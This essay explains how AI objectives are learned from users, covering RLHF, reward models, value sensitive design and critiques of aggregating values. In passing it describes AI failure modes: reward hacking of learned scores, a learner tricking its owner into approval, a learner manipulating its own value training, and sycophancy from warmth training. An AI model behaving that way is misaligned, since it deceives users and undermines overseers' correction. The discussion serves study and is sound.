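# User-centered value learning: whether AI objectives can be learned from the people a system serves

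## What learning values from users involves

In user-centered value learning, developers work out what an AI system should aim at by studying the values of the people who use it and of others it affects. It is a form of *value learning*, which means inferring a system's aim from evidence about what people value instead of writing that aim down by hand. The main alternative is to derive the aim from a general moral theory, and philosophers dispute which starting point is better. Methods for learning people's values range from interviews and surveys to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they chose. The developers of ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots use RLHF.

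Suppose a woman, plainly upset, tells a chatbot that a nursing school has rejected her for the third time. She pastes in her application essay, which has a dozen faults, and asks what was wrong with it. How blunt should the assistant be?

If an AI system's designers told it to "be honest", it would list all twelve faults in a user's essay, even though she may not be able to use the list tonight. If they told it to "be kind", its reply would send her into a fourth round with the same essay. Extra conditions (be gentler if the user seems upset, unless she has a deadline, unless she asked for frankness) help only with the cases the designers thought of. The designers could instead score each reply by how much better she feels afterwards, but flattery would score very well.

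Kindness is hard to specify, even when the instructions require facts to stay the same. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes instructions for making replies warmer through empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping every factual detail unchanged. Models that went through the warmth training still became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear.

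The general difficulty is older than chatbots. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recognizer of happy faces, voices and postures, then build a system that brings about as many of them as possible. Soares pointed out that the easiest way to do that would be to manufacture vast numbers of animatronic dolls that trigger the recognizer. If the designers forbid dolls, the system moves to the next easiest route. The goal is flawed because it leaves things out, and an optimizer will often push an omitted quantity to an extreme. Hibbard has since conceded the flaw, and his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, so a system should learn them statistically.

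### From value learning to RLHF

Soares compared value learning to computer vision. Nobody can write down by hand what a cat looks like in a video, but a program can learn to recognize cats from labeled examples, and perhaps a system could learn to rate outcomes the same way. Daniel Dewey had proposed a formal version in 2011, in which an agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each a way of scoring outcomes, and assigns each one a probability. The agent maximizes the expected score, updating the probabilities as it gets new evidence.

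Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of that discussion, explains how a value learner differs from an ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose the owner says "friendly" whenever she approves of an action. The reinforcement learner tries to get her to say the word, so tricking her into saying it works as well as earning it. The value learner treats the word as evidence about a hidden quantity, so tricking her would only make that evidence less reliable.

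Soares left open what a data set of values would look like. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, supplied a practical format. They were motivated by tasks like scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip. The researchers fitted a reward function to those choices and used it in place of a handwritten one. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most tasks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built a research program on this method of learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the agent on it. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow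 instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

Researchers have never settled on a shared vocabulary. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that some did not define value alignment, while the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow. A few terms therefore need defining.

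### Whose values, and what counts as a value

The nursing applicant is an *end user*, a person who uses the system directly. Her husband, who will pay the rent through another year of applications, is a *stakeholder* because the assistant's advice affects him, although he never sees it. End users are stakeholders too. An *annotator* is someone the developer recruits, usually for pay, to judge the system's outputs. Annotators need not be users of the system.

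The word "users" can cover several groups, and in commercial practice it also covers customers. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) notes that programmers typically reached InstructGPT through a software interface and used it to build games, copywriting tools and chatbots for other people. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out early versions on a test page, and they excluded data from finished applications. About 40 contractors then judged the replies and had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues concede that these guesses could be wrong, since "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", and describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers.

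A system can also learn different kinds of things from any of these people. An *instruction* is what a person tells the system to do. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. A *value* is something a person considers important and would cite as a reason for a preference. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes values as the abstract motivations behind opinions and actions.

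Suppose an applicant whose essay has twelve faults writes, "Don't soften it, list everything." Her instruction calls for all twelve. But if she is shown two replies, she picks the one that calls the essay strong. When asked a week later what mattered, she may answer that she wants to become a nurse and can't lose another year. That answer favors a third reply, which names the two faults that probably led to her rejection and leaves the other ten for the morning. It isn't obvious that her stated value should always take priority. People make their reasons sound more coherent afterwards, and a designer who overrides a plain request because of a theory about someone's deeper values is being paternalistic.

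### Choosing whom to ask, and asking them

Learning a working objective from users takes six steps: choose whom to ask, elicit their preferences or values, model each person or the group, aggregate the results, use them to train or constrain the system, and validate it. Liscio and colleagues describe a similar sequence and observe that researchers have largely not explored how the steps connect, although a mistake in an early step affects every later one.

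The choice of participants affects which values a system can learn. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors who did well on a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for spotting harmful outputs. This filter is defensible, but it makes the contractors unlike most end users. A small panel of experts carries a different risk, because if the panel leaves a value off its list, later estimates of how people rank the listed values won't recover it.

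*Elicitation* is any procedure that gets people to reveal their preferences or values, such as a survey, an interview or a series of choices. Liscio and colleagues write that direct questions about values often draw incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't reflect what people do. Choices are closer to behavior but don't show the reasons behind them, so Liscio and colleagues would also collect people's justifications. Answers also depend on context. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may put safety first in a pandemic.

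Users sometimes have no settled answer to give about what they value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) draws on a distinction that the philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts made in the 1930s between a person who knows what is right but struggles to do it and a person who does not yet know how to reconcile her own values. Dewey and Tufts thought the second person needs to reflect. If she answers a questionnaire before she has done so, it will record a guess.

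### From comparisons to a score

A common format for elicitation is the *pairwise comparison*, a question that asks which of two options is better. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning. To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each option a score *r* and sets

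$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will be preferred 50 percent of the time. If 75 percent of answers favor a gentle reply A over a blunt reply B, the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3. The formula sets the score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds, so r_A − r_B = ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap affects the predictions, so adding 10 to both scores changes none of them. Chess ratings also predict results from the gap between two players' scores.

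Because the gaps between scores add up, the model makes predictions about people that can be wrong. If 75 percent of people choose reply A over B and 75 percent choose B over C, the gap between A and C must be 2 ln 3, and the model predicts that 90 percent will choose A over C. Real people might instead split 60 to 40, and then no set of scores would fit all three results. Researchers commonly assume that an unobservable true reward function generated the choices, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains.

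The 75 percent is also ambiguous. One woman who picks the gentle reply three times out of four produces the same gap as four people, three of whom always pick it and one of whom never does. The formula also doesn't separate values from mistakes. Christiano and colleagues handled mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. The same 75 percent then implies a gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25, so the learned score depends on a guess about carelessness.

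Three replies need only a short table of scores. A chatbot can produce endlessly many, so developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a score, including for replies that nobody has judged. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine replies at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For each pair the training procedure computes a penalty:

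$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))}$$

The penalty is 0.29 if the network's scores give the chosen reply a 75 percent chance, and 1.39 if they give it 25 percent. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Where three in four annotators choose reply A, the average is lowest when A's score is ln 3 higher than the other reply's. In a cross-check, five such models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by annotators whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other annotators. The annotators agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons.

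### Aggregating, training and checking

*Aggregation* combines the values or preferences of several people into one objective or decision. The InstructGPT recipe has no separate step for this. Everyone's comparisons go into one data set, and fitting a single score to that data combines them. An explicit rule makes it clear how people's wishes are traded off. Say three users want bluntness of 2, 2 and 9 on a ten-point scale. The setting with the smallest total distance from their wishes is 2, which ignores the third user. The setting that minimizes the largest distance is 5.5, which none of them asked for. Users can also game this second rule, a weakness that Liscio and colleagues note in egalitarian rules of this kind. If the third user claims to want 10, the setting moves to 6, while the smallest-total rule still gives 2.

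RLHF then uses the fitted score for training. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, annotators first wrote good replies to prompts, and fine-tuning on about 13,000 such prompts produced a starting model. Rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts produced the reward model. In the last stage the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored well. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the basic version maximizes the average of

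$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability of the reply under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3β.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and optimizing hard against it exploits its errors. Soares retells a parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, and the classifier had learned to distinguish brightness. Similarly, if annotators favor gentle replies to upset people, the resulting reward model could reward reassurance anywhere, including in a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent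 from exploiting such weaknesses.

RLHF is thus only partly value learning in Bostrom's sense. Fitting the reward model treats people's choices as evidence about something hidden, but in the last stage the score becomes the target, as the word "friendly" was for the reinforcement learner. Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that a learner's existing values may lead it to manipulate the process meant to teach it new ones. Designers can also constrain the system from outside, with written rules or a vote, instead of relying on training.

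*Validation* means testing whether the learned objective matches what the people concerned value. Liscio and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which checks only that each process runs as intended. A failed validation does not show which step went wrong. In their example, the values inferred for a citizen, Amber, differ greatly from the group's. The list of values may omit one she cares about, the model may have misread her behavior, or the aggregation may be at fault, and finding out which requires consulting her again.

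Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the method reproduces the preferences of contractors beyond those who did the labeling. But Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness in training and asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the two measured somewhat different things. The contractors who rated the outputs were also guessing what the customers had wanted. Someone would have to ask the nursing applicant whether a reply served her, and her answer that night might differ from her answer after the next admissions round.

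## Why start from users rather than from moral theory

The designers of the nursing applicant's assistant could build in a moral theory instead of asking her what she values. A utilitarian would want whichever reply leads to the most happiness over time. A follower of Kant would rule out any reply that deceives her, however comforting. A virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and compassionate adviser would do. Philosophers have tested these views for centuries, whereas the applicant would be drawing on the experience of one bad evening. Several separate arguments still favor asking her, though they don't all support the same conclusion.

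### Arguments for asking

One argument starts from disagreement among moral theorists. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) gives the fullest version in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, arguing that no current moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth, because each major Western candidate either has badly counterintuitive implications in some known situation or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't persuade everyone else of it. The political philosopher John Rawls observed that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument don't remove the conflict. A designer who builds one theory into a powerful technology therefore imposes it on people who reject it. Hedging between theories, say 60 percent utilitarian and 40 percent Kantian, doesn't avoid this, since other people would choose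 different percentages.

This is a good argument against encoding one doctrine, but it doesn't yet give a reason to start from users. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. His candidates include human rights and the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Designers could use either without talking to the applicant. The argument also rests on a moral claim, that imposing values on people is wrong, though people with very different moral theories accept it.

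Even if everyone agreed on a moral theory, it would be too coarse to settle how an assistant should answer a particular user. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) criticizes most AI researchers for relying on classic theories such as utilitarianism to choose values, when systems in narrow domains need values consistent with those of their users and communities. General lists of values are also too coarse, including the widely used one that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz compiled from surveys around the world, with entries such as achievement, power and benevolence. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region and also employs its people. One person defends the factory because it is good for the community and another opposes it because it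 is bad for the community, so both appeal to the same value.

Precise principles have this problem too. One such principle is that fairness means doing the best for whoever is worst off. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues) points out that in lending this means avoiding wrong approvals, which push people into debt they can't repay, while in medicine it means avoiding wrong all-clears, which leave illness untreated. The same principle therefore requires caution about approving loans and about ruling out illness. This shows that a theory needs local information, but it doesn't show that we can do without the theory. And when the applicant says "be honest", her words are no more exact than Kant's, so asking her helps only if the questions are about particular replies.

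Arzberger and colleagues draw another argument from feminist philosophers of science, including Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway, who held that what people can know depends on their position in society. People at the margins often notice what the dominant account leaves out. The applicant knows that she works nights and that her husband is running out of patience, but the designers don't. The modest version of the argument is only that she knows facts about her life that bear on which reply is good, which is hard to deny. Arzberger and colleagues also hold that a value has no fixed concrete meaning until a situation arises. If they are right, this counts as much against surveys that collect people's values in advance as it does against moral theory.

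In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey treated judging what is worth wanting as a kind of inquiry. An aim is a hypothesis about what would resolve a difficulty, and a person tests it by acting on it and seeing the good and bad results. The applicant wants reassurance, gets it, resubmits the essay and is rejected a fourth time. She now has grounds for thinking that reassurance was the wrong thing to want. On Dewey's account, users' values deserve attention partly because people have tried them out. The applicant can say how another rejection would affect her, but an admissions officer is better placed to say which of the twelve faults caused the last one.

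The remaining argument doesn't depend on users' knowledge or judgment. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, including the choice of a system's values. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls this the procedural justification in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and notes that it is the intuition behind "no taxation without representation". The argument also gives the applicant's husband much the same claim to a say as the applicant, so anyone who relies on it has to consult people other than the users too.

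### Value sensitive design

Designers had a method for this kind of inquiry well before language models. Batya Friedman introduced value sensitive design in 1996 to make human values a design criterion alongside performance and ease of use. Liao and Muller describe three kinds of investigation that designers cycle through repeatedly. In conceptual work, designers ask which values, and whose, a technology should support. In empirical work, they study how people understand those values and rank them in practice. In technical work, they examine how particular features help or hinder those values. The method covers indirect stakeholders, such as the applicant's husband, as well as users.

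At the conceptual stage, the designers of the essay assistant might name honesty, kindness and the applicant's right to run her own life as relevant values. They might also identify the patients she may one day treat, who are indirect stakeholders and easy to miss. At the empirical stage, they would interview people whom nursing schools have turned down. At the technical stage, they might try a reply that lists two faults and shows the other ten only if she clicks a button.

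The method still relies partly on moral theory. In 2003 Friedman and Peter Kahn drew on ethical theories to recommend twelve values to designers, including welfare, privacy, ownership and autonomy. Critics replied that nobody has the grounds to declare such values binding on every technology and society, and that the list leaned toward Western, liberal and civic ideals. Researchers have since added interviews and card exercises that let stakeholders raise their own concerns. This makes the list less parochial, but designers still need some way to judge which concerns ought to shape the product.

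Liao and Muller of IBM Research applied the approach to AI and called for "user-centered value inquiry and value learning". They wrote a short story about parents ordering a robot nanny from a website, stopped where the parents choose the robot's attributes, and asked people to finish the story. In interviews, the reasons participants gave for their choices revealed priorities and conflicts among their values. The trial was one short workshop with six volunteers. It provides decent evidence that unfinished stories get people to explain themselves, but weak evidence about what they would want from a real robot nanny.

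### From what people value to what a system ought to do

The best-known objection is that no amount of this inquiry can establish what a system ought to do. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) illustrate it with the invalid argument that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow because it contains an ethical claim and the premise doesn't. A developer makes the same mistake by reasoning that an assistant ought to flatter applicants because most of them prefer flattery.

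Kim and colleagues give examples of what can happen when a system simply copies people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic messages. A robot wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, which worked well, but Kim and colleagues suggest that it would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. The researchers who trained it avoided this by choosing well-behaved pedestrians for it to copy, a choice the wheelchair did not learn to make. A majority vote can also endorse bad values. Kim and colleagues recall that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

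A defender can supply the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise because people's behavior includes a small but significant amount of cheating, and people don't themselves want all the values they see in others. In a later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) conclude, in effect, that no facts could justify the premise, because it needs an ethical argument. They also don't think asking professional ethicists would help, since studies have found experts' moral intuitions as open to bias as anyone's.

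But the premise they attack is much broader than a defender needs. A defender could claim only that an assistant should help an adult pursue aims she has thought about, as long as this wrongs nobody else. This narrower premise doesn't require the machine to imitate anyone, and it makes the applicant's answers relevant because they show what her aims are. It still needs a defense, which could rest on the importance of people running their own lives or on the claim that lives go better that way. So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks data about values is enough, but it doesn't defeat the case for users, whose defenders have to state and argue for a moral premise.

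Kim and colleagues combine principles with observation. Their example is a man who takes a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. Under their ethical principle, he may do this only if he could rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons did the same. He couldn't, because the shop would install security. The principle comes from philosophy, but the claim about shops is factual, and a machine could learn it. People's values enter the scheme only as facts of this sort. That seems right for a theft, but the right tone for a reply to one upset person depends almost entirely on facts, most of them about her.

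### Preferences that mislead or do harm

After three rejections, the applicant might sincerely ask for help applying for a cleaning job instead, because she believes people like her don't become nurses. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. A system that serves such preferences helps keep the deprivation in place. Other preferences rest on mistakes or addiction, and a person's choices don't reveal which preferences these are.

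Designers could aim for what she would want if she were rational and fully informed. Gabriel finds this insufficient because, on David Hume's view of reason, someone can know everything and still want to harm herself or others. He sees more promise in people's interests, such as health, education, autonomy and social relationships, because people disagree less about these than about what reason demands. The assistant could then help with the cleaning application and mention that applicants with her grades often get in on a later attempt, if that is true. Somebody has still decided that her old ambition deserves protection from her present mood, but this is less troubling when the assistant tells her about the decision and she can overrule it.

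A better statistical model can't correct for people's biases by learning them along with their preferences from choices alone. It also has to assume something about how people reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that shows why. A record of choices fits the theory that people are imperfectly pursuing what they want no better than the absurd theory that they are systematically pursuing the opposite, and preferring simpler models doesn't separate the two.

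Users can also want things that hurt other people, whether from malice, a wish to control how others live, or ordinary self-interest. In one study that Baum cites, a self-driving car's energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how its makers programmed it. The car's occupants benefit from faster travel, while almost everyone else benefits from lower energy use. If the car learns its default settings from its occupants, it will learn to drive faster, without any input from the people who breathe its exhaust. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion concerns one person and one agent, a setting in which this problem can't arise.

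Designers can respond by consulting non-users as well. They can ask the neighbors, but not future generations or animals, and elections routinely leave out children, though about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen. Designers therefore have to choose someone to speak for those who can't answer. Alternatively, they can limit what users may ask for. The obvious candidate is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Read literally, the principle would forbid driving, since every trip pollutes a little, so designers need a view about how much harm is too much. Learning only from users is therefore indefensible for a car. The essay assistant is a much easier case, because the applicant bears most of the consequences herself.

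In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for broad public participation in governing AI is weak, and that such participation takes a lot of resources and overlaps with existing institutions. He would rather make those institutions more democratic. If a company interviews a thousand people, keeps the findings it likes and ships the product it had planned, the interviews don't make its decision legitimate. I think a defender of consultation should grant this.

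The thousand people's answers are still evidence about their values, and the company may owe it to them to ask. But the authority to act has to come from somewhere else, such as a legislature or the consent of the person concerned. The applicant's consent is enough when she chooses how blunt her own feedback should be.

### Baum's three choices

Baum's objection applies even when designers sincerely consult everyone. He argues against the idea that a system should act on society's combined ethical views, which he calls social choice ethics. Society has no single combined view to discover. The result depends on whose views count (standing), how designers find out what those views are (measurement) and how they combine them (aggregation), and each of these is an ethical choice.

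The self-driving car shows what depends on standing. For measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people care about gains and losses the later they come. The estimated discount rates ran from −6 percent to infinity, and much of the spread appeared to come from differences in method. Read as yearly rates, the numbers are startling. With a discount rate of *d*, a harm of size *H* that arrives in *t* years counts today as

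$$\frac{H}{(1+d)^t}$$

At a discount rate of 5 percent, a harm of 100 that is twenty years away counts as 38. At −6 percent it counts as about 345, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. The car would slow down for future people or ignore them depending on which study's rate its makers used. A similar conflict can arise within one person, such as Baum's imagined environmentalist who drives fast. The car would learn to speed if it recorded her driving, but to save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. Both methods are inexpensive, and each has some claim to capture what she really values.

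Combining the answers also raises problems beyond the impossibility theorems of voting theory. Some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, a system can weigh these values against each other only by treating both as less absolute than they are. Tay combined its users' views by learning from every message, so the people who wrote the most had the most influence.

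Designers can't leave these choices to the machine, because any procedure for making them must already include some people and exclude others. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In a follow-up paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could also bias the outcome by changing the society itself, through fertility policy or even genocide. Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Marija Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that adding up people's views moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often out of sight, without replacing them.

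This undermines one motive for consulting people, the hope that designers could then avoid thinking about ethics. It also undermines the claim that crowds give better answers, unless someone supplies an independent standard of "better". People still have a claim to be consulted, though a weaker one, since Baum allows that asking them can reduce how much designers impose. The arguments about coarse theories and local knowledge are almost unaffected, because neither depends on consultation being neutral. For example, the applicant knows how much a fourth rejection would hurt her, whether or not the designers were right to leave out her future patients.

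Baum thinks his argument also strengthens the case for building in a theory. That is harder to accept, because a utilitarian faces the same three choices. She must decide whether future people and animals count, how to measure happiness, and how to trade one person's against another's. Baum says these decisions can matter more than whether a designer starts from people or from a theory. If both approaches have the problem, it favors neither. But a designer who consults people settles less alone. She still decides whom to ask, but the answer can surprise her, whereas adopting a theory means deciding both whom it covers and what it requires of them. Designers can also check how much their choices matter by repeating the exercise with different ones. If the car drives at the same speed whether or not pedestrians have a say, the decision to include or exclude them needs little defense.

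### Positions in between

Most positions draw on both users and moral theory. Even Arzberger and colleagues say that their situated values rest on a normative basis, such as utilitarianism.

The simplest arrangement lets users decide within fixed moral limits. The applicant can choose how blunt the feedback is, but she can't have the assistant forge a reference. Gabriel suggests human rights as a source of limits, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions each contain their own reasons for supporting them. He also sees a trade-off. Nearly everyone accepts rights against violence, but these leave most decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support. Ethical codes for AI are not yet a substitute. A 2019 review of 84 documents found them converging on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but the principles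 were defined differently from one document to another. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South and Central America had little representation. It is a serious weakness that so few of the world's people have helped set the limits, because the limits matter most for people whom designers can't consult.

In *reflective equilibrium*, a method that Rawls named, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure, until they agree. Designers could do this with public judgments. Suppose most applicants say they want an assistant to call a weak essay strong, but the designers' principle forbids deception. The designers might explain that a fourth rejection is likely, ask again, and drop the finding if people change their minds. If people still want the praise, the designers might narrow the principle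 so that the assistant may hold back criticism but may not say anything false. This fits the reply to the is–ought objection, because people's judgments count as evidence but don't settle the question. But two groups that start from different judgments may reach different conclusions, and somebody has to decide when to stop revising.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* departs furthest from what people say they want now. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 for an AI powerful enough to take over the world. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where those improved wishes agree. This is meant to correct for ignorance and adapted preferences, and it spares the programmers from writing their own morality into the machine. They would still have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate and by what process.

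Baum doubts that more reflection reliably improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which would mean the end of humanity, and Baum thinks Benatar's earlier views were probably better. Reflecting in groups can also lead to groupthink. A more practical problem for a system meant to serve its users is that the applicant can't check the assistant's claim that a wiser version of her would have wanted the harsh reply. The assistant could instead give her the relevant facts, let her sleep on it, and ask again. She could then confirm or reject the result herself, though it would fall well short of what an ideally informed person would want.

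Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. That approach treats people as roughly maximizing their preferences, takes this as the standard of rationality, and defines alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or the sum of many people's. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these values sometimes can't be reduced to a common scale. They conclude that a system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. For instance, applicants and nursing schools might agree that a good essay adviser always points out faults serious enough to get an application rejected, and lets the applicant decide when to hear about lesser ones.

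This has an advantage over asking people which of two replies they like, because they say directly what an adviser ought to do. Baum's objection still applies, though, because somebody must decide who has a stake and what counts as agreement, and the applicants may want gentler advisers than their future patients would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one thesis.

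Most research has not taken up these distinctions. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They also note that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with language models that judge other models' outputs. When a model is the judge, even the contractor who guessed what the applicant wanted is no longer part of the process. They warn that replacing annotators in this way could close off ways for people to contest a system's values.

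## Teaching a system one person's values

When a system serves one person and hardly affects anyone else, its designers don't have to decide whose views count or how to combine them, which are two of Baum's three choices. They still have to find out what the person values. The nursing applicant might tell her assistant to be "supportive", but she would then have to convey what she means by it, and she doesn't have time to write a program or judge thousands of replies.

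### Explaining a value in conversation

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a chat system for learning one person's values, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). Psychologists have found that people facing an unfamiliar choice often work out their preferences as they go, so the system prompts users to reflect during the conversation.

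Their main test used a small computer game in which four agents share a 6×6 grid scattered with apples and garbage. Each agent owns one quarter of the grid as its orchard. The blue agent earns points for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The user watches the blue agent and decides whether it treats its neighbors respectfully. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes the same work in more detail, including how the conversation runs.

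The user first types that she wants the agent to act respectfully. The system has more than 1,000 recorded clips of the agent's behavior. She can't watch them all, and a random handful might look alike. The system therefore converts each clip into numbers that record where everything is at each step, groups similar clips into clusters, and shows her the clip nearest the center of each cluster. For each clip she sees, she writes one to three sentences about whether the agent was respectful and why.

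A language model then receives her explanations and a drawing of each clip made of text characters, and guesses the rule behind her answers. It might guess that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things she could consider, such as whether the agent helps pick up garbage or steals apples. She says whether each one matters to her. If the suggestions change her mind, she can go back and explain the same clips again.

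Next, the system looks for clips that the language model can't classify with confidence. The model goes through a second pool and gives each clip a probability of being respectful and a probability of being disrespectful. The uncertainty of a clip is

$$U = 1 - |p(\text{respectful}) - p(\text{disrespectful})|$$

The uncertainty is 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.90 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. The user explains the most uncertain clip, and the system adds her explanation to the record and searches again. This repeats until no clip's uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. She therefore spends her time on borderline cases, where an answer is most informative.

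The resulting reward model is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains a description of the game, the whole conversation and a new clip. Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, which was trained on human judgments, it is not trained on the user's judgments. It gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. It receives the whole clip, so it can apply rules about the order of events, such as collecting garbage before apples. It also takes a lot of computation, because an agent in training may need millions of rewards and each one requires a call to the language model.

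The applicant's assistant could use the same procedure. It would show her four or five very different replies to an essay like hers and ask her which ones were supportive and why. Then it might guess that she rates a reply lower when it opens with the essay's faults, and ask whether it also matters to her that the reply identifies the fault that got her rejected.

### What the studies found

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo taught the system what they meant by respect. The conversation took 16 minutes on average, and the researchers limited everyone to one pass through each loop. Each participant then labeled the same 50 clips. Twenty of each person's labels served as the test, and the other 30 were available to train ordinary neural networks for comparison. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should stay on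 course or swerve, given who would die in each case.

| Method | Examples per person | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 4 for respect, 6 for the car | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 4 for respect, 6 for the car | 59% | 53% |
| A separate small network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One small network for everybody | 30 | 48% | 77% |

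The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on the clips a person called respectful and its accuracy on those she called disrespectful. A method that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent.

IRDA did best in the first study, although it had only four explained clips from each person while the networks had 30 labels. It beat the version without reflection by nine points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 13. In the second study, it beat the same baseline by twelve points, with a wider interval of 4 to 27, but both small networks did much better. They had five times as many examples per person, and their input was a list of 26 numbers describing each dilemma. When the researchers gave networks pictures of the dilemmas instead, the personal ones fell to 67 percent while the pooled one stayed at 77. So conversation works well with a few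 examples, but someone willing to label 30 may get a better model from a simple network.

An accuracy of 68 percent is also low for a reward model that will be used to train an agent. Blair and colleagues never trained an agent with these reward models. They cite earlier work in which agents were about as accurate as the reward models that trained them, but an agent optimized heavily against one of these models would have many mistakes to exploit. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are several generations old, so repeating the study with current models might well produce a higher score.

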